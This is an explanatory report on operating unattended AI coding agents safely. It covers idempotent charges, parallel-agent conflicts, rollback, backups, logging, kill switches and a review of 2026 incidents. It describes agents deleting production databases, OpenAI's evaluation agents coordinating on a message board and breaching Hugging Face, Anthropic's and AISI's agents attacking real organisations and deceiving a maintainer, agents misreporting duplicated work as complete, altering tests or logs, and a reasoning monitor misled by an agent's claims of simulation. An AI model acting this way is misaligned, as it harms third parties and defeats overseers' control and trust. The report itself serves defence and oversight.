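Illumio's respondents mostly agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named explicitly defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, says this is because it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, Nandakumara says, but they rarely do.

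## Preventing and undoing damage to code and data

Permissions and approval gates determine whether a worker may charge a customer, but they don't ensure that the charge happens only once or that anyone can restore a table the worker deletes by mistake. A crash, a slow network or two workers editing the same code can cause such damage without an attacker.

### A crash between the charge and the record

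Suppose the worker has repaired the invoice job and runs it for 400 customers. For each customer, the job sends a charge request to the payment service and then marks the invoice as paid in the company's database.

1. The job has finished 211 customers and requests a charge for customer 212.
2. The payment service charges the customer.
3. The worker's machine crashes before the job can mark the invoice as paid.
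4. Ten seconds later, the orchestrator starts a new worker, which finds 189 unpaid invoices, including customer 212's.
5. The new worker runs the job for those invoices, and customer 212 pays twice.

The record of completed invoices limits the damage, since without it the second run would charge 212 customers twice. Marking each invoice as paid before requesting the charge wouldn't help, because a crash between the two steps would leave customer 212 uncharged while the database showed the invoice as paid. A session log outside the harness, as in Managed Agents, helps the next run find where to resume, but at best it would contain a charge request with no reply, which wouldn't show whether the charge went through.

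The new worker could check the payment service's list of charges before repeating the request. The job could also make the charge idempotent, which means that repeating the request has no further effect. To do this, it sends an idempotency key that identifies the charge. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result and takes no more money.

| What happened to the first request | Repeat it blindly | Check the list first | Repeat it with the same key |
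|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | One charge | One charge | One charge |
| The charge went through but the reply was lost | Two | One | One |
| The service is still processing it | Two | Two, if the check comes too early | One |
| The network delivered it twice and reported success | Two, with no retry at all | Two, since nothing prompts a check | One, if the first request had a key |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve the third case. Let *T* be the longest the worker takes to get the charge done when the first request was lost, and λ the delay before a new charge appears in the list. If the first request goes through after a delay

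δ > *T* + λ

the customer pays twice. Until then, the worker sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost, so it does what it would do in that case and charges again. A worker that knew the longest possible processing time could wait that long before checking, but few services publish one.

### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested nine models with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment, that fail in controlled ways. The models completed tasks such as billing customers and notifying finance, and each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

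When a charge or message had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models repeated it in just 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. They repeated it in 56% of cases when the request was still in progress. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of cases. Without the "exactly once" instruction, the rate of duplicates that a check could have prevented rose from 12% to 22% across six models, mostly because of the weaker models.

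Once every service accepted idempotency keys, agents used them in 98% of cases without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. Li therefore recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

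How the harness builds the key matters for a queue that replaces crashed workers. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

*k* = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket)

This works when the same agent retries promptly. But a new worker may have a different ID, start in a later time bucket or word an email differently, and any of these differences would change the key. For the invoice job, a key based on the invoice number would stay the same after the crash.

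Waiting is more practical overnight than when a customer is watching. When Li delayed requests by 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking got 84% of episodes right, compared with 34% for agents left to themselves. Idempotency keys attached by the harness got 94% right in under two minutes. But many services, including email in LIMBO, don't accept keys. With those services, the worker can only check, wait, or leave the message unsent and report that it doesn't know what happened.

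Automatic retries in the software beneath the agent reduced the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated the request before reporting the problem to the model. An operator should therefore turn off such retries for any action that isn't idempotent.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Parallel workers can damage each other's code even if each does its own ticket correctly. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could easily occur in billing. One worker adds a cache of prices and makes the existing update function clear outdated entries. Another adds a bulk update that writes new prices directly to the database. Git merges the two changes without a conflict, but after a bulk update the program keeps using the old cached prices.

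*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested two agents given separate requests for the same code. Some pairs of requests called for conflicting edits that a careful programmer could reconcile, and others required the two changes to agree on an interface. The table gives the share of pairs for which the final code satisfied both requests when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

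| Arrangement | Conflicting edits | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two in parallel, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two in parallel, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |

Messages helped little because agents read them late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then each left the merging to the other. Working in sequence recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as working in parallel. The extra time is often acceptable for a company whose tickets only need to be ready by morning.

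When agents worked in sequence on conflicting requests, however, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handoffs. Showing agents the edit history raised overwrites from 15% to 30% across both kinds of task. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook a colleague's edits for failed attempts at their own request. The second agent's ticket therefore needs to mention the first request, and the tests for both requests should run at the end.

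These tasks were designed to conflict, so they don't show how often ordinary tickets do. Xia and colleagues found interference in 97% of runs on constructed tasks but in only one of 834 runs based on real, reviewed changes to Django, a web framework. Review had probably removed most incompatibilities from the real changes, whereas ten agents' overnight work hasn't been reviewed yet. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found merge conflicts in 27.67% of 107,026 agent pull requests on GitHub. They included only unmerged requests, which probably raises the rate. Conflicts occurred in about 10% of two-line changes and nearly 30% of 25-line changes.

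Warnings about a collision often reach agents too late. In nine scripted scenarios in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents without coordination produced 13 merge conflicts, agents that received warnings produced 12, and a planner that never scheduled colliding tasks at the same time produced none. Symphony's blockers can also keep tickets from running at the same time, but only if someone knows beforehand that the tickets will collide.

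### False reports and inherited errors

Agents rarely report damage of this kind. In 90% of the LIMBO episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Someone who reads only the final reports in the morning would miss most of these duplicates. Li found them by reading a ledger of what the services had done. The invoice company could similarly compare the payment service's list of charges with its invoices.

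A false report does more harm when other tasks depend on it. If the invoice worker wrongly marks its ticket "Done", Symphony releases every ticket that was waiting for the repair. Later agents correct few of the errors they inherit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Barrak's study of systems with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a planted error eventually reached every agent in five of six frameworks, including some with agents assigned to review the work.

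Pitre, Hou and colleagues classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents discuss a question over multiple rounds (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). They also labeled a sample of successful debates without knowing the outcomes. The table compares how often each kind of error appeared, adjusted for differences in subject matter.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
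|---|---|---|
| Recovery: ignoring or losing a correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus: for example, agreeing too early | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning or misunderstanding the task | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the agents corrected them. Increasing the team from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures, but giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The tests were mostly question-answering debates among open-weight models, some of them small, so the percentages don't apply to agents working through a ticket queue.

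Checking also mattered in tests closer to operational work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST, a classification of multi-agent failures from the University of California, Berkeley, to agents conducting investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. In MAST's own results, 32.3% of failures came from misalignment between agents, including 6.8% in which an agent should have asked for clarification but went ahead. An unattended worker can't ask anyone, so ambiguous tickets may cause this failure more often overnight.

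### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of the online development platform Replit. The agent was working in development but could also change the production database, and it deleted data there. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and "the rollback did work", according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY.

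Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change live code. According to NDTV, Masad also said Replit already had backups that users could restore with one click.

In April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It was working in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it found mismatched credentials. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, reports that the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.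 The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account. Crane writes that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to an operation such as changing a domain.

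The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with the volume, and its latest other copy was three months old. Railway eventually restored all the data from disaster backups it kept at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, customers arrived for cars at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

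Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and now also delays the deletion of backups. It plans to make the scope of each token clearer.

### Protections from the first edit to the last backup

The simplest protection is to have the worker use copies. On the invoice ticket, the worker would change its own branch of the code and test the job on a copy of the database. The copy needs its own credentials, since both Replit's and PocketOS's agents reached production while doing development or staging work. During testing, the job should also connect to a test version of the payment service, or it could charge real customers.

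The next step is to stage changes so that none takes effect until someone has reviewed them all together. Railway stages changes to a project's services and databases, and users can discard individual changes before deploying the rest. In April, however, the agent bypassed staging by using the older interface. Staging therefore protects production only if the worker's credentials can't change production directly.

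A protected branch does the same job for code, provided the code host blocks merges without approval. The worker also shouldn't control the tests used to judge whether a change is ready. Agents in Xia and colleagues' experiments sometimes edited the test files, so the experimenters discarded those edits and ran their own tests on the merged code. Changes need to be tested together because they can pass separately and still fail when combined. Even when Mediratta and colleagues let each parallel agent debug against the tests for its own request, only 38% of conflicting pairs worked together.

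Delayed deletion protects data when a worker does reach production. Abdelwahab explains in an earlier post that Railway's system marks a volume for deletion and calculates when to remove it. A 48-hour delay is long enough overnight but too short for a weekend. If a worker deletes a table at 22:00 on Friday, the deletion becomes final at 22:00 on Sunday, before the engineers return. The company would need a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone on Saturday.

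Backups are the last resort, and deleting them should require credentials that no worker holds. A backup that the worker's token can delete protects against a failed disk but not against the worker. PocketOS recovered its data only because Railway had a copy that the agent's request couldn't remove. Companies should also practice restoring their backups, because 30 hours of uncertainty can do serious harm even when the data survives.

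### Rolling back a worker's files

Snapshots let an operator undo a worker's recent steps without going back to an older backup. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), keeps a Git repository separate from the user's own. It saves a snapshot of the project there at every step that changes files, and one command restores an earlier version.

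Restoring only the files can leave running programs in a state that no longer matches them (*DeltaBox*, 2026). For example, a test server might still hold settings from a file that the rollback removed. Snapshots that include running programs avoid this, but they used to be slow. *Planarian* (2026) took a snapshot after every tool call and added 1% to the running time of system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On software build tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%.

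In a transactional sandbox, an agent's action either succeeds completely or leaves the files as they were. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) tested one that added 14.5% to running time, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. An agent that takes 200 actions in a night would run about six minutes longer, a small delay for being able to reverse a bad change.

Rollback can also help agents finish their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the conversation and the workspace files at each of the model's decisions. A stuck agent can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without the system and 87.8% with it.

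In one task, an agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. An agent without rollback tried to recreate the files but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

After each submission, the benchmark reported which requirement the agent had failed. A worker on an ordinary ticket may get no such feedback and never detect that it should go back. The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

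### What nobody can take back

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. It can't reverse a network request or a change in an outside service. The company can reverse some outside actions itself, for example by shutting down an unwanted cloud server or refunding a charge. Even then, the original action had effects. LIMBO counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice. No later action can reverse an email to five thousand customers or the disclosure of their records. The company can send a correction or ask recipients to delete the data, but it can't make them forget what they have read.

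Rollback can cause an agent to repeat an action. Suppose the invoice worker emails finance and then returns to a point before the email. The restored conversation no longer includes the email, so the worker may send it again unless its note mentions it. It is safer to delay such actions until the code has passed its tests, and to record them where a rollback won't erase them.

### How one bad run affects later ones

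A mistake can also outlast its run in files and records that later workers use.

| What remains | How it can cause harm later | How to review or reset it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket workspace | The next worker builds on broken or half-finished files | Restore a clean snapshot before a retry |
| Build cache | Another job runs files that a bad run left there, as in the Cline attack | Give each run its own cache and discard it afterwards |
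| Instruction files such as `WORKFLOW.md` | The harness puts a mistaken rule into every later prompt | Have a person review each change, and restore an older version if needed |
| Shared memory | A wrong conclusion reaches unrelated tickets | Share as little as possible and delete entries from bad runs |

Zhuang and colleagues' tests suggest that a partial reset can be worse than none. Agents succeeded 62.2% of the time without any rollback, but only 43.9% of the time when AgentRewind restored the conversation and left the changed files in place. When it restored the files but left the failed attempt in the conversation, they succeeded 65.9% of the time. Symphony's retries resemble the conversation-only reset, because a new worker starts a fresh conversation in the old workspace.

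Erasing everything doesn't work well either. When the notes from failed attempts were erased too, the success rate was 51.2%, probably because agents repeated their mistakes. Agents did best with clean files, a clean conversation and a short account of what had failed. But the worker that failed writes that account, so the account can repeat the worker's misunderstanding or an instruction the worker read in a customer's complaint.

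There is no reliable automatic check for harmful entries in shared memory, so someone may have to trace them by hand, which requires a complete record of past runs. In Managed Agents, the session log keeps the original events even after the harness has shortened the model's prompt, and the harness can reread them. If shared memory contains a lesson that customers without a postcode need no invoice, an engineer can look for the run that produced it and see whether the finance department ever said so.

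## Detecting misbehaviour and stopping the workers

An engineer can trace a false lesson in shared memory to its source only if there is a record of the run that produced it. The same record can also show that something is wrong with a worker in time to stop it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that agents under test had taken unauthorized action against other organizations or people. Their systems had usually recorded these actions, but often nobody noticed for weeks or months.

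### What to record and where to keep it

To reconstruct what happened on the invoice ticket, an investigator needs six things for each action:

| Record | On the invoice ticket | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The ticket's number and the exact text the worker received | Someone edits the ticket later, and nobody can tell what the worker's instructions were |
| Worker | The worker, its model and the number of the attempt | A retry looks like part of the first attempt |
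| Credential | The token behind the call | After a leak, nobody knows which token to revoke |
| Tool call | The operation, its arguments and the time | The log shows that the worker sent an email but not to whom |
| Result | The reply, including errors and refusals | Failed attempts to open the payroll tables leave no trace |
| Parent run | The run that filed the ticket or delegated the task | A leak split between two workers looks like two harmless runs |

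A credential identifies a worker only if no other worker uses it. OpenAI's research agents shared a login, so it couldn't identify which of them had written a file to the package server.

Workers should be able to add to the record but not change it, as with Muruaga's audit store or the session log in Managed Agents. OpenAI found that models in its evaluations sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

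The monitoring system needs similar protection. In July, agents broke into part of OpenAI's infrastructure and read secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. If those credentials allowed an agent to switch off sensors or delete alerts, it could have hidden its later actions. A company should store monitoring credentials where no worker or orchestrator can read them.

### Who can stop one worker, one queue or everything

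| What stops | Example of a mechanism | Who might hold the authority |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | Moving its ticket out of the active statuses in Symphony | The ticket's owner, the engineer on call and an automatic monitor |
| One queue | The pause in Automattic's version of Symphony, which survives a restart | The engineer on call |
| Everything | The emergency halt in logicalicy's version, which software can't clear | On-call security staff, without a manager's permission |

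Of these, only an automatic monitor works at night without someone having to wake up. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now runs such a monitor on its own evaluations. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

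Whoever receives an alert also needs a rule for handling unclear evidence. Since its July incident, OpenAI has let the staff it pages end the experiments concerned. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof from stopping the agents to letting them continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

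Restarting the workers should require more authority than stopping them. A needless stop loses the invoice company a night's work on some tickets, while a premature restart can repeat the incident. OpenAI's new response plan makes approval to restore a system a separate decision and assigns responsibility for it in advance.

### How OpenAI missed its agents' message board

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without its usual cyber safeguards, system prompts or auto-review. The network controls were supposed to keep the agents off the open internet.

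| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents on separate tasks began leaving each other notes on the package server | No response recorded |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator control of the server | An alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
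| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable | Responders found the compromise, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt one |
| July 7–8 | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No alert recorded |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
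| July 19 | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

The agents got out by exploiting flaws in the package service and then used credentials that other people had left exposed online. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks.

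The alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, was the best chance to prevent it. Responders already knew that agents were exchanging notes and using the package server to reach other systems. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks and attack systems. A company could make the same mistake with a repair agent, whose job gives it a plausible reason to open configuration files and restart services.

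After the outage, OpenAI fixed the server but didn't address the agents' cooperation. The leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had found it a week earlier. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. The research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the first message board and the internet route were available, and the repairs that removed the route didn't undo what the model had learned from it.

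### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, and some of those tasks may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason about a task.

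The missing file behind the first note in May was the same kind of problem. OpenAI hadn't meant to create impossible tasks, but broken tasks are hard to avoid when there are so many.

Some tickets in a queue will be impossible to complete. If the invoice worker's database password has expired, for example, Symphony will keep assigning workers to the ticket all night, and any of them might look for an administrator's password instead. Repeated failure on one ticket wastes money, but it is also a useful warning sign, and operators can see it in the orchestrator's records without interpreting the model's reasoning.

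### The response on July 19 and 20

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the final alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. They regained administrator access with a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the server's cache. Killing the earlier workers would not have removed this material. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

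Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using models from the research model's family, but it found and shut down another version on July 29. A company can't quickly stop every copy of an agent unless it knows where each one is running.

Neither company could connect the two incidents from its own records alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and told Hugging Face that day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21.

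OpenAI is isolating its research agents more strictly and extending chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads an agent's written reasoning and actions. Before the incident, this monitoring had focused on internal coding agents, but OpenAI now aims to cover every workload that has tools. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate process should touch, and automated tests of whether its controls still work. Its new response plan includes unauthorized coordination between runs among the behaviors that trigger escalation, so a message board like the one in June should now be escalated even if it has done no damage.

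### AISI's one-hour response

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all between July 25 and 28.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

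On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had terminated every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

That response was fast, but by then the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. AISI was not monitoring the runs in real time, and is now building a monitor to do so. It had a simpler system to stop than OpenAI did, with a single evaluation and agents that never tried to break out of their sandbox. Even so, the two cases suggest that the decision to stop matters more than how quickly an alert arrives, because AISI stopped everything related to its incident before understanding it, while OpenAI's responders understood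 much of theirs on June 27 and let the run continue.

One agent left public messages inviting others on the same challenge to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI's agents ran in isolated virtual machines but could all reach the same public website, which served much the same purpose as OpenAI's package server.

### What Anthropic found in old transcripts

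OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations. The earliest incident dated from April.

All three happened in exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. As in the other cases, the models ran without cyber safeguards. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

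- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, realized that the company was real, and stopped.

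Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

The July search also missed an incident because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and that set was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else of similar severity.

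Investigators needed to know what the agent could actually reach in each run. A record of the intended network settings wouldn't have helped, because the intended setting was "no internet". Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Saving the result with each run would make a later search much easier.

In the January incident, the model broke into other organizations' systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't. Symphony's retries can put a worker in a similar position after it refuses a ticket.

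### Disclosures in autumn 2026

OpenAI found more incidents when it reviewed earlier activity. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologized because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation in June. One of the sites was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Australian government said the agent accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

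An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal on June 18. OpenAI found out in mid-August and told the agency responsible, Services Australia, on September 10 by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency read the email the next day and informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on September 15. Bot Mutiny, a small site, took these dates from OpenAI's statement and press reports for its summary, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

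In July, Anthropic contacted the affected organizations three days after finding the incidents, and later had to correct its explanation of why Claude had acted as it did. Giving notice early can mean correcting the explanation later, but it lets organizations replace their passwords sooner if they need to.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers smaller incidents, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions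 on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. They may still be more relevant to an ordinary company, because an agent can submit a form or work around a limit without being asked to hack anything. They are also harder to detect, because a worker that submits one wrong form produces no unusual traffic and crashes no server. To catch it, a monitor would have to compare the action with the ticket.

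### How long detection and notification took

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notification | What led to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days (July 11 to 20) | Same day | An internal alert, then evidence that matched Hugging Face's |
| AISI | Up to 3 days (July 25 to 28) | At most 7 days (before publication on August 4) | An alert about outgoing traffic |
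| Anthropic's first three incidents | About 3 months for the earliest (April to July 24) | 3 days (July 27), though one organization had not yet responded by July 30 | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About 7 months (January to August) | Weeks at most (by September 9) | Preparing transcripts for an outside review |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | About 8 weeks (June 18 to mid-August) | Nearly 4 weeks (September 10) | A review of earlier activity |

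The two cases that live alerts uncovered took days to detect, while those found by searching old records took months. The searches were quick once someone started them; Anthropic, for example, found its first three incidents in about a day. A company that can't afford live monitoring could shorten the delay considerably by having software scan each night's records before the engineers arrive.

The first row makes OpenAI's monitoring look worse than it was and its response look better, because an internal team had seen the message board by late May, more than six weeks before the breach. An organization that measures only the time to the first alert would miss this problem with the response.

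### Which safeguards would have caught these incidents

Both companies later tested whether their safeguards would have caught the incidents.

| Safeguard | What the company found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's filters on customer requests | They would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe |
| Codex's production harness and system prompt | In a new test based on ExploitGym, attacks on outside infrastructure could fall to under 1% of the rate with a simpler prompt |
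| Codex auto-review | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| OpenAI's expanded chain-of-thought monitoring | It would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic's live blocking monitors | They caught the behaviors reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | They would have blocked all three of the main incidents |
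| Claude Code's auto mode | It would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's new offline chain-of-thought monitors | They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The offline monitor failed because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the attack as doing no real harm. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, which protects it from this kind of error, but it would still have missed one incident. A company that relies on a monitor of the agent's reasoning should therefore add one that judges only actions and network traffic.

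OpenAI's claim that a page would have come more than a day before the breach is plausible, but responders had already received an alert two weeks before the breach. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitor. Notes like the agents' first ones might also never go through auto-review, because the agents needed only a login that OpenAI had provided to write them, and using it might not have required review.

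All of these tests benefited from hindsight, since the companies knew what they were looking for. OpenAI calls several of its results preliminary. Neither company says how many false alarms the new monitors would raise on ordinary work, and too many would teach staff to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic has seen something similar in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives.

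The cyber classifiers would also do little about many of the failures likely in a ticket queue, because they screen for hacking. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, used a valid token to make an ordinary deletion request.

### Failed containment or misaligned models

Many security specialists would explain these incidents as failures of containment. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says the Hugging Face breach is more about containment than about the attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's first three incidents. There is good evidence for this view. Anthropic's agents used an open connection and basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. At OpenAI, a shared login with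 write permission made the first message board possible.

In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents. It called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, mainly because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

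Anthropic changed its mind after replaying the Mythos 5 run from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model shown single tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it pursued the task recklessly.

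The research model that stopped by itself looks less reassuring after the same kind of test. In most replays, it kept attacking.

Containment alone also can't easily explain why models behave differently under the same conditions. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. These runs weren't fully independent, since later agents reused what an earlier one had left. But Anthropic found a similar gap in a simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%.

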